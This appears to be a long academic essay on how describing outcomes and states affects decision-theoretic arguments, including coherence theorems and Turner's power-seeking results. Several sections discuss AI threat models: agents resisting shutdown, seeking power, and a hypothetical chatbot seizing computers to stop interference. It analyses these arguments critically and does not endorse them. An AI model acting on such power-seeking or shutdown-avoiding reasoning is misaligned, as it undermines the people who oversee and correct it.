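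Splitting outcomes is harder to accept in another case that Mamou discusses, an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease is expected to kill 600 people. Given a choice between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving everyone, people usually choose the certain option. Given a choice between 400 certain deaths and a one-third chance that nobody dies, they usually gamble. The two choices are the same if an outcome is the number of people left alive. If "200 are saved" and "400 die" are separate outcomes, the choices differ, and people who switch are not being inconsistent. The axioms do not distinguish this excuse, which seems bad, from the guest's, which seems good.

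### Maurice stays at home

The philosopher John Broome proposed a way to tell good splits from bad ones. His example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice explains that turning down the mountains to stay at home would make him look like a coward. If "home, having turned down Rome" and "home, having turned down the mountains" are different outcomes, his ranking is consistent, with the first at the top, then Rome, then mountaineering, then the second.

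Broome's target was a view he named after David Hume. A moderate Humean, as Broome (1993) in *Can a Humean be moderate?* defines the term, believes that no preference is irrational taken alone, even one for the destruction of the world over a scratched finger. Some combinations of preferences are irrational, however, and intransitive ones are among them. Broome objected that transitivity constrains nobody if people may split outcomes however they like. Mamou reconstructs two remedies that he offered:

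- The principle of individuation counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If looking like a coward is no reason to care, then home is a single outcome and Maurice's preferences are cyclic.
- A rational requirement of indifference lets Maurice split outcomes as finely as he likes, but he must be indifferent between two of them unless some difference makes a preference rational.

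The requirement of indifference means that when an outcome is divided without good reason, an agent's preferences about it must carry over to each of the resulting outcomes. Both remedies make transitivity a real constraint again, but they also count some individual preferences as irrational, which a Humean cannot accept. Broome concluded that the moderate position fails, because a Humean must either allow any pattern of choices or stop being a Humean.

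Those who would let any preference separate outcomes have tried to limit when it can do so, without judging the preferences themselves. The philosopher James Dreier would ask Maurice whether he cares how staying at home relates to the alternative he turned down. If Maurice hadn't noticed the cycle, or had noticed and didn't mind, he is irrational. Dreier tests this with a comparison Maurice can make only in imagination, between mountaineering and staying at home after an offer of Rome. If he prefers home there, the split reflects something he cares about.

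Mamou finds the test unreliable. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but for her the outcome that changes with the alternative is Rome, where knowing she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She prefers mountains to home whatever the alternative was, so she fails Dreier's test, though her choices seem as reasonable as Maurice's. Dreier could extend the test to every such relation, but people would then have to compare many options that nobody could ever offer them.

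Mamou's own reply to Broome is that decision theory starts only after someone has described the problem. Whoever gives a description claims that it includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice can defend the list that counts staying home as one outcome or the list that counts it as two, but he can't claim that both are complete. He is inconsistent if the first list is complete, but not if the second is. The axioms don't determine which list is right, so Mamou calls for a separate theory of representation.

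Broome's rule is the less useful one for predicting what a machine will do. A system might value swapping fruit for its own sake, and a proof that this is irrational would not stop it from trading. Dreier and Mamou ask what the agent in fact cares about, which is what a forecaster needs to know. A forecaster cannot fully answer that question from choices alone, because the comparisons that would settle it are often ones that no agent can face.

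### Must an advanced AI maximise utility?

An influential argument about AI depends on how finely outcomes are divided. Bales traces it to Stephen Omohundro, who sketched it in 2008, and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed it. According to the argument, an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility can be led through a series of trades to a sure loss. Developers will put great effort into making advanced systems competent, and a competent system would avoid sure losses. So advanced systems will behave as if they maximised expected utility.

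Thornley denies that any theorem establishes the first step. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not involve losses or exploitation. "Dutch book" arguments concern sure losses, but they restrict an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns policies that do worse than some alternative in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments have their own assumptions, and Thornley thinks an important one is false.

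The trouble is with Completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still has none when a dollar is added to the egg. If the agent were indifferent, the extra dollar would make it prefer the egg, so it must instead have a gap in its preferences. A trader lets the agent either take the egg or go on to choose between the album and the egg minus a dollar. The agent's preferences allow it to go on and then choose the egg minus a dollar, which is worse than the egg it could have had.

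But the agent can follow a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It then takes the album, because it has turned down the egg. Thornley shows that if an agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming and can plan ahead, this rule protects it from every money pump for Completeness without making it act against any preference. An agent with gaps in its preferences can't be an expected utility maximiser, so an agent can avoid sure losses without being one.

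The rule makes the agent's choice depend on what it gave up earlier, as the split fruit did. No utility function over eggs and albums represents Thornley's agent, but Shah's construction gives one over whole histories that fits everything the agent does. The results are compatible because they use different outcomes, so a claim that advanced AI "will be a utility maximiser" is ambiguous until someone states which outcomes it refers to. Bales suspects that the money pump for Completeness does succeed for his purposes, since he treats a preference as only a disposition to choose.

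Bales rejects the argument for a different reason, which is that a system can violate the continuity axiom without being open to a money pump. For example, a system might pay the same penny to avoid any chance of some disaster, whether that chance is 10 per cent, 0.01 per cent or smaller. This violates continuity, but each penny lowers the chance of disaster, so nobody can guarantee that the system ends up worse off.

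He also doubts that developers would remove every opening for a sure loss. Company boards face fierce competition and still decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles even if each member's preferences are transitive. Swindlers rarely need victims with cyclic preferences, since lies and superior knowledge work well enough. Consistency also has drawbacks. Calculating expected utilities becomes intractable when an agent distinguishes enough possible states of the world, though a coarse enough description makes it tractable again. A system with cyclic preferences also has a reason not to build a consistent successor. If it prefers C to A and the successor prefers A to C, the successor will use resources to swap C for A, which the original system considers worse. Bales expects competition to push systems towards consistency, mostly in situations that they meet often or where others could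 exploit them.

The objection most relevant to descriptions is that the conclusion that a system maximises some utility function would be uninformative even if it were true, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Bales infers that forecasters have to restrict the utility functions, perhaps by studying current training methods or by arguing that capable systems will have simple goals. The prediction then depends on assumptions about a system's goals, although it seemed to need almost none.

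### Fixing the outcomes in advance

Wentworth and Lorell, in *A simple toy coherence theorem*, accept the need for a restriction and think critics have missed it. In their view, coherence was always about utility over some specific things. Their theorem concerns an agent in a world without chance, where only the state at a final time T has value. They prove that some policies are optimal only under the trivial assignment that gives all final states equal value.

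Suppose the cleaning robot's doors no longer lock, it can move between any two rooms in one step, and its policy is to stay where it is. If it starts in the Kitchen, it ends there although it could have reached the Dock, so the Kitchen must be at least as good as the Dock. By the same reasoning, the Dock must be at least as good as the Kitchen, so the two have the same value. This holds for every pair of rooms, so all of them must have the same value. The general proof links such equalities into chains, and it excludes the policies whose chains connect all the final states.

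The theorem does not require a trader, so it avoids the objection that nobody will bother to exploit a machine. It also extends to policies that are only nearly optimal. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the proof fails if the agent is uncertain which state it is in. They also explain that the ban on earlier rewards matters because, if rewards could be chosen freely at every step, any policy would be optimal for some reward function, as in Shah's construction.

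Even when only final states have value, the theorem's conclusion depends on what those states record. We can split each room by a log of the robot's past moves. The new model projects onto the old one, but each route now leads to a different final state. If the value of a final state is the number of times the log shows the robot staying put, then staying is optimal, although the values are far from equal. So the theorem's conclusion about this policy still holds after the split only if the values are carried over from the old model and therefore don't depend on the log.

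Looking only at final states also doesn't show that the agent that paid for its own apple nine times made a mistake. If less money is better, every trade was a good one. To call the trades a mistake, an observer has to assume both that only the fruit and money the agent ends up with count and that more money is better. Under those assumptions, $1 and an apple is worse than $10 and an apple, and any value in swapping itself is irrelevant.

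This restricted version of the coherence claim predicts that a capable agent that cares only about certain listed goods will not accept a sure loss of them. Even with the outcomes fixed, this is weaker than the claim that the agent maximises expected utility. Thornley's agent avoids such losses despite having gaps in its preferences, and Thoma argues that agents with Allais's preferences can avoid them too, provided that they value gambles only for the outcomes they may lead to.

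The unrestricted version, that a capable agent maximises the expected value of something, is true of the robot at the wall and so predicts nothing. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies to Shah that the pressure towards coherence still makes goal-directed behaviour, which consistently makes certain favoured outcomes more probable, more likely. This is plausible where some process rewards those outcomes. Training that rewards a system for the money it has at the end will discourage circular trades, but training that rewards it for each swap will encourage them.

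## The view that a conclusion which changes with the description is an artifact

Splitting one final state into a million can reverse what most goals favour, although every agent with a goal defined over the old states behaves as it did before. On one view, a conclusion that changes when someone rewrites the list of states, while the agent and its world stay the same, is an artifact of the list and not a fact about agents, just as "twice as warm" is an artifact of the Celsius scale.

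Decision theorists had much the same argument in the 1950s, over how to choose between options when you know nothing about the probabilities.

### Choosing in complete ignorance

Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared rules for choosing when the result depends on which of several "states of nature" holds and the chooser can't assign probabilities to them. The version he published in 1954 includes two axioms that correspond to renaming and splitting. He wrote options as rows of a table and states as columns, which explains the name of the second:

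- Symmetry: the ranking of the options does not depend on the labels of the states or of the options.
- Column duplication: the ranking stays the same when someone divides a state in two and each option pays the same in both parts.

Suppose you have to choose between two acts before you know the weather. Act 1 pays 5 if it rains and 0 if it is dry. Act 2 pays 2 either way. The state "dry" could also be described as two states, "dry and windy" and "dry and calm". The wind makes no difference to either payment.

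| | Rain | Dry | Average over two states | Average once "dry" is two states | Worst case on either list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Act 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If you give every state equal weight, you pick act 1 from the first list and act 2 from the second. If you go by the worst case, you pick act 2 both times. Both rules satisfy symmetry, but only the worst-case rule satisfies column duplication.

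Critics of averaging object that it changes your choice even though you have learned nothing about the weather. When the list has three states, averaging treats dry weather as twice as likely as rain, which someone who is completely ignorant has no reason to believe. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, considers column duplication the property that best captures complete ignorance, because dividing a state into substates should not affect the decision.

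Averaging relies on the principle of indifference, also called the principle of insufficient reason, which Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed in 1774. Under this principle, you assign equal probabilities to possibilities when you have no information that favours one over another. You first need a partition, a division of everything that might happen into mutually exclusive possibilities, but the principle doesn't provide one. Halpern and Koller's colourful object illustrates this problem.

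A symmetric prior over goals is the principle of indifference applied to what an agent wants. In the seven-state example, splitting state 3 made it less likely that the agent goes right. But for a forecaster betting only on "right" or "down", it doesn't matter which of the lower states the agent values most, so those states are duplicates, like the two kinds of dry weather.

Philosophers raise this objection even where the probabilities are known. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, uses it against theories on which people should ignore any state whose probability is below some threshold, say 0.003. Suppose a military commander wants to test a missile that has a 0.004 chance of going astray and killing 100 civilians. The commander can't ignore a chance that large, so a theory that forbids killing civilians forbids the test. A second commander has an identical missile, but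 if it goes astray it will hit either a building with 99 people in it or one with 101, with a probability of 0.002 each. Both probabilities are below the threshold, so the second commander may fire. If a risk is divided among enough states, people following such a theory can ignore it, however large it is.

### The price of ignoring every split

The claim that splitting a state never matters is harder to maintain than it looks. Suppose one bet pays 10 if it rains and 0 if it is dry, and a second pays 0 if it rains and 10 if it is dry. By symmetry, the two are equally good. If we split "dry" into windy and calm and list the payments in the order rain, windy, calm, the bets become (10, 0, 0) and (0, 10, 10). By column duplication, they are still equally good. By symmetry again, (10, 0, 0) is as good as (0, 0, 10). So (0, 0, 10) is as good as (0, 10, 10), although the second pays 10 more on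 a dry and windy day and never pays less.

A bet that pays 0, some amount between 0 and 10, or 10, depending on the state, is at least as good as the first of these bets and no better than the second, so all three are equally good. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) uses this step in a short proof of a theorem that the economist Leonid Hurwicz found in 1951 and later refined with Kenneth Arrow. Anyone who accepts both axioms, along with transitivity and a weak form of dominance, must be indifferent between options that share the same best and worst results, whatever the other results are and however many there are.

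Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, turns the same reasoning into an impossibility theorem. It concerns five conditions on a rule for choosing in ignorance:

- Swapping an option's results between two states, neither of which seems more probable, makes the option neither better nor worse.
- Splitting a state into duplicates doesn't change the ranking.
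- Adding a third option doesn't change the ranking of the first two.
- The ranking is transitive.
- An option that is at least as good in every state, and better in one, is better.

No rule satisfies all five conditions. Gustafsson thinks we should drop the splitting condition. He concludes that the standard objection to Laplace's rule is too strong, because it also rules out every plausible alternative. The worst-case rule avoids the trouble with splitting only by violating the last condition, since it treats (0, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 10) as equally good.

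If you delete duplicate states and average over the rest, your choice between two acts can depend on which other acts are available. In the weather example, you would choose act 1 however finely someone divided "dry". Now suppose there is a third act, which nobody would want, that pays 1 if it is dry and windy and nothing otherwise. The two dry states are then no longer duplicates, so you average over three states and switch from act 1 to act 2.

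The worst-case rule has another drawback. Suppose a friend promises you 5 if the day is dry, whichever act you choose. Act 1 now pays 5 in either weather, while act 2 pays 2 in the rain and 7 in the dry, so the worst-case rule switches from act 2 to act 1. A bonus that you get whichever act you choose seems a poor reason to change your choice. Maskin reports a theorem of Milnor's that averaging over the states is the only rule that satisfies symmetry, is unaffected by such bonuses and meets a few ordinary requirements of dominance and consistency. Sinn (1980), in *A Rehabilitation of the Principle of Insufficient Reason*, defends averaging in a similar way, by showing that two of the axioms behind expected utility imply it.

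The artifact view is too strong if it condemns every conclusion that depends on the list of states, because we would then have to give up every rule that prefers (0, 10, 10) to (0, 0, 10). It is easier to defend the weaker view that dependence on the list is a defect when nobody can give a reason for using that list. Gustafsson agrees that arbitrariness is a real problem, but says that everyone faces it. He considers treating two states as different only if some possible option has different outcomes in them. Outcomes count as different unless rationality requires indifference between them. This resembles Broome's requirement of indifference for Maurice. Gustafsson suspects that the proposal would vastly increase the number of states, since for almost any way of dividing a state, some possible act turns out differently in the two parts.

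### A log of past actions

The forum writer ofer made the best-known argument of this kind about power-seeking, in an exchange with Alexander Turner. Any environment's state can be extended to include a log of every action the agent has taken, with no effect on anything else. Different sequences of actions then always lead to different states, because their logs differ. If the environment is deterministic and the agent always has the same number of actions, the states form a regular tree in which every state branches into the same number of new ones and no branches rejoin.

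In such a tree, every state has the same POWER (the average over many goals of how well an agent can do from that state) if each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. This is because the tree ahead of every state has the same shape. For the same reason, every action is equally likely to be optimal. Yet adding the log didn't change what the agent can do.

Suppose a robot has two buttons and ten turns, and presses one button each turn. The first press either shuts it down for good or leaves it on. If it stays on, each later press takes it to the Kitchen or the Study. If it shuts down, something else presses the buttons on the remaining turns, at random or otherwise, but the presses have no effect. Only the state after the tenth press has value, and each possible final state is assigned an independent random value. A modeller could have the state record only whether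 the robot is Off, in the Kitchen or in the Study, or could add a log of all ten presses, or the film from a camera on the wall.

In the model, these idle presses count as the agent's choices, so the log still records them, while the film shows only a robot that doesn't move.

| What the final state records | Final states if the robot shuts down | Final states if it stays on | Share of goals for which shutting down is best |
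|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Location and log | 512 | 512 | 1/2 |
| Location and film | 1 | 512 | 1/513 |

Staying on has no advantage with the log, but with the film it is better for almost every goal. If we carry over the goals from the first row, so that the log and the film have no value, the share is 1/3 in every row.

ofer thinks the middle row shows that POWER with independent rewards doesn't measure what people mean by instrumental convergence. Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different final goals favour the same means, such as survival or resources. If that claim was true of the robot's world, an inert log can't have made it false.

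### Turner's replies and ofer's rejoinders

Turner accepted the mathematics. His first reply was that adding the log changes which goals are being considered. If avoiding shutdown is better for most goals in the original model, it is still better for those goals when they are carried over to the new one, because none of them depends on the log. But it is no longer better for most goals if they are drawn afresh over the new states, because nearly all of these goals depend on the log. Such goals can reward any sequence of actions, as in Shah's construction, so Turner expects no shared tendency among them.

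Turner made the same point about a chatbot that sells things. Its state is all the text so far, including any text it produces after the customer has closed the window, so nothing that happens in the world can change which strings it is able to produce. Apart from the names of its states, this model is the same as one of a machine that writes a string into slot 1, then slot 2, and so on. Nobody would expect most goals over filled slots to favour one string over another, and renaming the states can't change that. ofer answered that a chatbot trying to maximise the customer's payments might find a string that takes over the customer's computer, and then many other computers, to stop anyone from interfering. Turner replied that this is one goal, and that instrumental convergence is about most goals.

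His other reply was that the log is unlike anything in a real room, because it goes on recording the agent's choices even after the agent has been blown up. With a camera, an agent that is gone can't affect what the film shows, so the usual reasons for avoiding destruction apply. The bottom row of the table supports this, since the extra detail there makes the tendency much stronger.

ofer had an answer to this too. Instead of destroying the robot, seal it in a box from which it can't affect anything outside. If the box is a tiny part of the world, the robot is as good as dead for most purposes, but it can still move around and leave different traces inside. No supernatural log is needed, and the sealed robot has as many final states ahead of it as a free one with the same number of moves.

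According to ofer, the real world may already contain such a log. If a world is deterministic and time-reversible, its present state fixes its past, so anyone who knew the position of every atom could work out what the agent had done, unless two actions would have had the same effect. The robot's steps warm the floor and stir the air, and these effects never completely disappear.

The argument works only if "reversible" means that each complete state of the world could have come from just one earlier state, whatever the agent did. Being able to undo an action isn't enough. A robot in a corridor can undo a step to the left with a step to the right, but its position doesn't show whether it took either step. The stronger condition is plausible if the state is a list of atoms, but it is false for most models that researchers use.

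ofer also argued that something as small as a log shouldn't change what most objectives favour. Turner replied that the log's structure matters, not its size, because the state separates cleanly into the log and everything else. Anyone can use the log to write a goal that rewards a chosen sequence of actions. Turner thought such goals were much harder to find without the log, and he challenged ofer to write one that makes Pac-Man begin by circling the level counterclockwise.

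By the end, neither ofer nor Turner was defending a uniform count of goals as a forecast. ofer wanted to weight each goal by the chance of meeting an AI that has it, which would favour goals with short descriptions. Few of those involve the log in detail, because a goal that assigns an arbitrary yes or no to every log of ten presses needs a list of 1,024 answers. Turner pointed out that some goals about the log do have short descriptions, such as a reward for any log that starts with a given sequence. But he also thought that the goals people would give an agent have a lot of structure, so some form of instrumental convergence should appear in practice.

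ofer seems right on the narrow question. The log changes the tally but not the agent's abilities, so the tally can't measure those abilities. Turner's first reply preserves the share of 1/3, but only for someone who already has a reason to start from the three locations. A modeller who started from the logs would carry over a different population of goals, almost none of which could be stated in terms of locations. Weighting goals by simplicity might supply a reason to start from the locations, but it would require a language in which to measure the length of a description, so the result would still depend on a choice of description.

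None of this counts against instrumental convergence itself. ofer's argument relies on it, since the objection is that POWER becomes equal in every state, and so stops favouring survival, even though survival in that world is as useful as ever.

### Dreamland

Thorstad uses a similar construction to challenge the conclusion that agents tend to avoid shutdown. He starts with an environment from Turner and colleagues in which an agent can enter a room on the left or right, or shut down and stay in a single state forever. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave but can move between in one step. Each state in Dreamland stands for some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

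If Dreamland is large enough, the options inside it contain a copy of the options in either room. The theorem on optimal actions then implies that, at every discount rate, entering Dreamland is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of a goal as going left is, and at least as many as going right is. By the reasoning that led to the conclusion about shutdown, most agents would enter Dreamland.

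Thorstad thinks Turner and colleagues have two options, both bad for them. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland. But then the danger isn't durable, meaning hard to fix, because designers could remove it by teaching their agents about Dreamland. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy with this reply, but making it means giving up the counting argument. If an agent would treat a huge network much as it treats a single shutdown state, then we can infer little about whether it will avoid shutdown from the fact that a model has only one shutdown state.

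Formally, Dreamland is a split of the shutdown state. If we map all its states back to "shut down", the old transitions return, so an agent with any goal carried over from the old model prefers what it preferred before. Actually building a Dreamland would be different, because it would give the agent new things to do. The first option also looks less comfortable for designers than Thorstad's description suggests. An agent that wants to make money would gain nothing from counting sheep, however many ways it could count them. Most goals on the list would lead an agent to choose Dreamland, but that helps designers only if training picks goals roughly evenly from the list.

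Defenders of the theorems could take the second option without giving up on counting. They could argue that training can make an agent care about what happens in the rooms but is unlikely to make it care whether it has counted 40 sheep or 41, so only differences in what happens in the rooms should count as separate states. This would give a reason for a particular list, as the weaker version of the artifact view requires, but it would rely on a claim about training that is not part of the theorems.

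### How far the objection reaches

The log and Dreamland both defeat an argument that goes directly from "most reward functions on this list favour staying on" to "an AI will probably resist shutdown", but not an argument that starts from particular goals. An agent that wants to cure a disease will usually do better if nobody switches it off, and so will an agent that wants to make money. Splitting states can't change this, because each goal carries over to the new description and each agent still prefers the same actions.

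The standard informal statement of instrumental convergence falls between these. Thorstad quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, on which certain means would help an agent "for a wide range of final goals". If the "wide range" is a set of examples, the claim survives redescription just as its examples do. If it is a proportion of all possible goals, someone has to decide how to count them, and the objection applies.

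Thorstad separates this claim from the stronger claim that a wide range of agents would actually pursue those means. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. To argue that AI systems will disempower humanity, one must also show that they would want power enough to accept that result. Thorstad draws on the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's conclusion that nobody can show agents to be power-seeking in a troubling sense without substantive assumptions about what they are like and what they want. For Thorstad, these include assumptions about how a system learns and what it trains on.

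## The view that the agent's own encoding fixes the states

Turner once agreed that his theorems depend on subjective choices by the modeller. By May 2021 he had changed his mind, for the reason given in the title of his post *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*. An artificial agent receives inputs and issues actions in definite formats. According to Turner, these formats and the workings of the task determine which states the model has. On this view, a modeller who splits a state into several that the agent's inputs don't distinguish has made a mistake about the agent.

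### From inputs to a model

When engineers train a policy, they build a function that takes an observation and returns an action or a probability for each action. They must choose what counts as an observation, such as a camera image or a Pac-Man screen, and what counts as an action, such as a number from 1 to 10 sent to a motor. Turner calls these choices the state encoding and the action encoding. Together they form an interface between the agent and its surroundings. If the agent's next observation depends only on its current observation and latest action, the observations are the states of a Markov decision process, and the transition probabilities are facts about the task.

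Suppose the cleaning robot's only sensor detects which room it is in. The sensor has four readings, so the model has four states, and the dock is one of them however many settings its lamp has. If engineers add a light sensor and a lamp switch, the model has six states. Docking is best for one third of goals with the original robot and three fifths with the modified one, so the figures don't conflict.

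Turner's example is a Pac-Man player about to run into the red ghost. A critic could say that being killed by this ghost is really 5 googolplex different final states (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros), so most goals would favour dying at once. Turner accepts that inference but points out that the premise is a factual claim about the encoding, and that it is false. It implies that the player's inputs differ among all these deaths, so that a reward function could give each of them its own value. But a screen of 50,000 pixels in 16 colours carries only 200,000 binary digits, and telling 5 googolplex states apart would take more than 10^100.

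Halpern and Koller left open which redescriptions a conclusion ought to survive. On Turner's view, once we specify the agent, we can choose only the names of its states, and renaming them never changes the count. Someone who splits state 3 into a million states, or adds a log of past actions that the agent never receives, is asking the theorems to hold under descriptions that no actual agent uses.

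### Who chooses the interface?

The researcher Adam Shimi agreed with Turner's conclusion but thought it only moved the subjective decision to the choice of encoding, which determines the states. Shimi proposed a Pac-Man model with three states: the start, death by the red ghost, and "live happily ever after", which replaces everything that could follow an escape. In this model, dying and escaping each lead to one final state, so as many goals favour dying as escaping.

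Turner replied that he wasn't claiming there is one right encoding. A forecaster who wants to predict what the agents we build will do starts with the dynamics of the world and considers the encodings that developers might supply. The forecaster then decides how likely each reward function is under each encoding and applies the theorems. For example, a forecaster might be 90 per cent sure that the robot senses only its room and 10 per cent sure that it has the light sensor and the switch. With a symmetric prior in each case, the chance that docking is best is 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 3/5, or 36 per cent. The forecaster's uncertainty about the encoding is ordinary uncertainty about how the robot is wired.

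This seems a good answer to the charge that anyone can pick whatever states they like. Shimi's three-state model is formally a legitimate merging, but a player that received it as input could hardly play the game, because after the first escape its input would be the same wherever the ghosts were. Shimi himself also thought that the need for good performance rules out his model, and that the need for simplicity rules out models that record every past action. He doubted that any single encoding balances the two perfectly, but he expected the reasonable ones to be similar enough that the power-seeking tendencies would probably stay the same.

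Turner thought it plausible, but did not claim, that the choice of encoding makes little difference in practice. A forecaster needs something like this to be true, because otherwise the prediction would have to be redone whenever developers changed an input format.

Shimi also asked how to check a claim such as the one about 5 googolplex states. If researchers had to watch optimal agents to learn how many states the model contains, the theorems would no longer predict anything, and the experiment could be disastrous if the agents did seek power. Turner answered that nobody has to run an agent, because the encodings are part of its design and, together with the dynamics, determine the model.

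### A blank game-over screen

If the encoding fixes the states, a conclusion about agents can depend on what a game displays after it ends. Daniel Filan raised this in his interview with Turner on the podcast AXRP (2021). Filan wasn't sure whether Pac-Man's final screen includes the score or only says "game over". If it only says "game over", every game has the same final state, so the argument from many possible endings doesn't apply.

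Turner conceded that with a single final screen, players who maximise average reward won't necessarily tend to stay alive. He also agreed with Filan that in that case they are a poor model of how a smart agent would behave. He proposed looking instead at agents that give later rewards only slightly less weight than earlier ones.

A small example shows why this can help. Suppose a player can die now or make one of three moves, each leading to a different screen for one step and then to the blank game-over screen. At any discount factor between 0 and 1, surviving is better if at least one of the three screens has a higher reward than the blank one. If the screens' rewards are drawn independently, this is true for three quarters of goals. The player therefore tends to survive again, but this tendency now depends on the screens along the way.

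Adding the score to the final screen gives the player no new moves and no new way to escape a ghost. On the encoding view, the tally should still change, because the designer can now reward particular scores on that screen. This is a reasonable account of what a designer can reward, but an odd explanation of why a player would avoid ghosts.

### Seeing only part of the state

A Pac-Man screen shows the player the whole situation, but the real world is not fully observable, as Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge. Suppose the cleaning robot has only a camera near the floor, and the Kitchen and the Study look identical from there. The robot can't tell from the image which room it is in, so the images can't serve as the states of the old model. To tell the rooms apart, the robot would have to remember which door it used.

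In a footnote on his blog, TurnTrout, Turner says he thinks his point also holds for environments like this. But a modeller could now define the states in several ways: as the true situations, including what the robot can't see; as the full history of images and actions; or as some summary of that history. In the forum discussion *How important are MDPs for AGI (Safety)?*, one contributor suggests that an algorithm could learn such a summary, as a mapping from histories to states, and adds that no finite set of states may preserve the exact dynamics. If the agent learns the summary, engineers can't determine it from the design.

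An agent's reward can also depend on something other than what its sensors register. One commenter on Turner's post suspected that a general analysis becomes fragile whenever this happens, and expected it to be the usual case in practice. For example, a person might reward the robot for a spotless Study that its camera never shows. The reward then depends on whether the Study is spotless, which the state encoding leaves out.

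The counting argument itself doesn't require full observability, as Turner showed in a later post on TurnTrout. His agent sees a black-and-white image through a webcam and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips pixel 1 on the first step, it "dies", and its later actions don't affect what it sees. Take a version with four pixels and three more steps after the first, and compare starting with pixel 1 to starting with pixel 2. The result depends on what the goals assign values to:

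- Whole sequences of images: starting with pixel 2 leaves 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible sequences, while dying leaves one. Goals that favour surviving outnumber the others by 64 to 1.
- Final images only: the agent can end with eight different images if it survives and one if it dies, so the ratio is 8 to 1. (Each flip changes whether the number of black pixels is odd or even, which puts half of the 16 images out of reach at the last step.)
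- Sequences of images and actions together: a dead agent's useless actions now count, so there are 64 sequences on each side and no tendency either way.

The camera, the actions and the dynamics are the same in all three cases. The encodings determine what the agent can see and do, but not whether its goals concern the last image, the whole film, or the film and its own actions. Turner made much the same point to Filan when he said that the interface through which someone specifies the objective really matters.

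Partial observability does help Turner answer ofer's argument about reversible worlds, because a robot with a camera can't see the record of its actions in the atoms around it. Turner notes that without full observability, reversibility isn't enough to make the tendency disappear.

A language model is a harder case for him, because its input normally includes the text it has already written, so different replies lead to different inputs, at least until old text drops out. If the model goes on writing whatever happens, like the chatbot whose customer has left, the count is the same for every reply. If someone can end the conversation, replies that keep it going lead to more possible texts, and the tendency returns. Engineers can check which is true of a given system. But if the model is managing a company's accounts, the number of texts it could still write is little guide to whether being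 switched off would interfere with that job.

### What a reward can express and what it trains

Even if the encoding fixes the states, developers can't in practice give each state its own reward. They reward features, such as eating dots or scoring touchdowns. In another post on TurnTrout, Turner explores how this changes the share of goals that favour each option. An agent can settle in one of two places on its left or one of three on its right. If each place has an independent reward, the best one is on the right for three fifths of goals. The left has a triangle and a blank place, while the right has a circle, a star and a blank place. If the reward instead depends only on the shape the agent is standing on, and every shape has some positive value, two thirds of goals favour the right.

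Making the reward depend on features can also weaken a tendency. Turner mentions a case in which the odds might be 1,000 to 1 in favour of surviving when every state can have its own reward, but are even when the reward depends on two features. The odds are also even if the reward can depend only on whether the agent is alive or dead. This reproduces the even split in Shimi's three-state model without changing the agent's inputs.

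The counting argument requires a swap that turns every plausible goal favouring the left into another plausible goal favouring the right, and features can rule out any such swap. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the agent's two coordinates, and the agent can go left to places where neither coordinate is positive or right to places where neither is negative. If both weights are negative, the agent goes left, and it still goes left when the weights are exchanged.

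Turner later added a warning to the top of both posts, and he now considers it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying goals. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, an essay on TurnTrout, he argues that in many training setups reward "chisels" patterns of computation into a network. For example, a reward for picking up trash strengthens the routines for recognising trash, seeking it and putting it away. On this account, reward doesn't signal to the agent how good an outcome is, and deep reinforcement learning won't produce agents that primarily value the reward signal.

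If he is right, the encoding defence loses an important step. Turner dismissed the 5 googolplex states partly because no reward function over the player's inputs could distinguish them. But what a reward function can distinguish need not match what a trained system values. Two screens that differ by one pixel are separate states under the encoding, yet training may produce a player that treats them alike. A trained system might also value something it can only infer. For example, a robot might try to keep a room clean even though it can't see the room. The encoding limits behaviour, since an agent can't systematically respond to a difference that has never affected its inputs, but it doesn't limit what the agent is trying to bring about in the same way.

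*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2023) describes agents that learned to use keys to open boxes. Boxes outnumbered keys during training. When keys outnumbered boxes in testing, the agents collected as many keys as they could, even though they couldn't use them all. The intended goal was to open boxes, but the agents had learned to collect keys. Nobody could have predicted this from the input format, because it allowed for both goals.

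According to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern has argued, contrary to Turner's account, that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The encoding defence is stronger for a system that predicts its future rewards and plans to increase them, because only differences that change its predicted reward matter to its plans.

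In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx sets out a formalism that allows for both possibilities. In the standard Markov decision process, the agent both learns from reward and aims at it. In the alternative, a hidden parameter fixes what has basic value, and reward signals are observations. Someone who wants a donut and then reads that it has 600 calories may want it less, without receiving any new reward. The standard process is a special case of the alternative, so a modeller who uses the standard process has assumed that reward and target are the same.

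It is hard to tell from a system's behaviour whether they do. In a later follow-up on TurnTrout, Turner argues that a model's written reasoning doesn't strictly settle what its primary motivations are, and he calls for more careful tests. A forecaster who wants to count goals faces the same difficulty. A network's design shows which differences reach it, but only experiments can show which of those it has learned to ignore and which others it has learned to infer.

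## The view that the description states what the agent may care about

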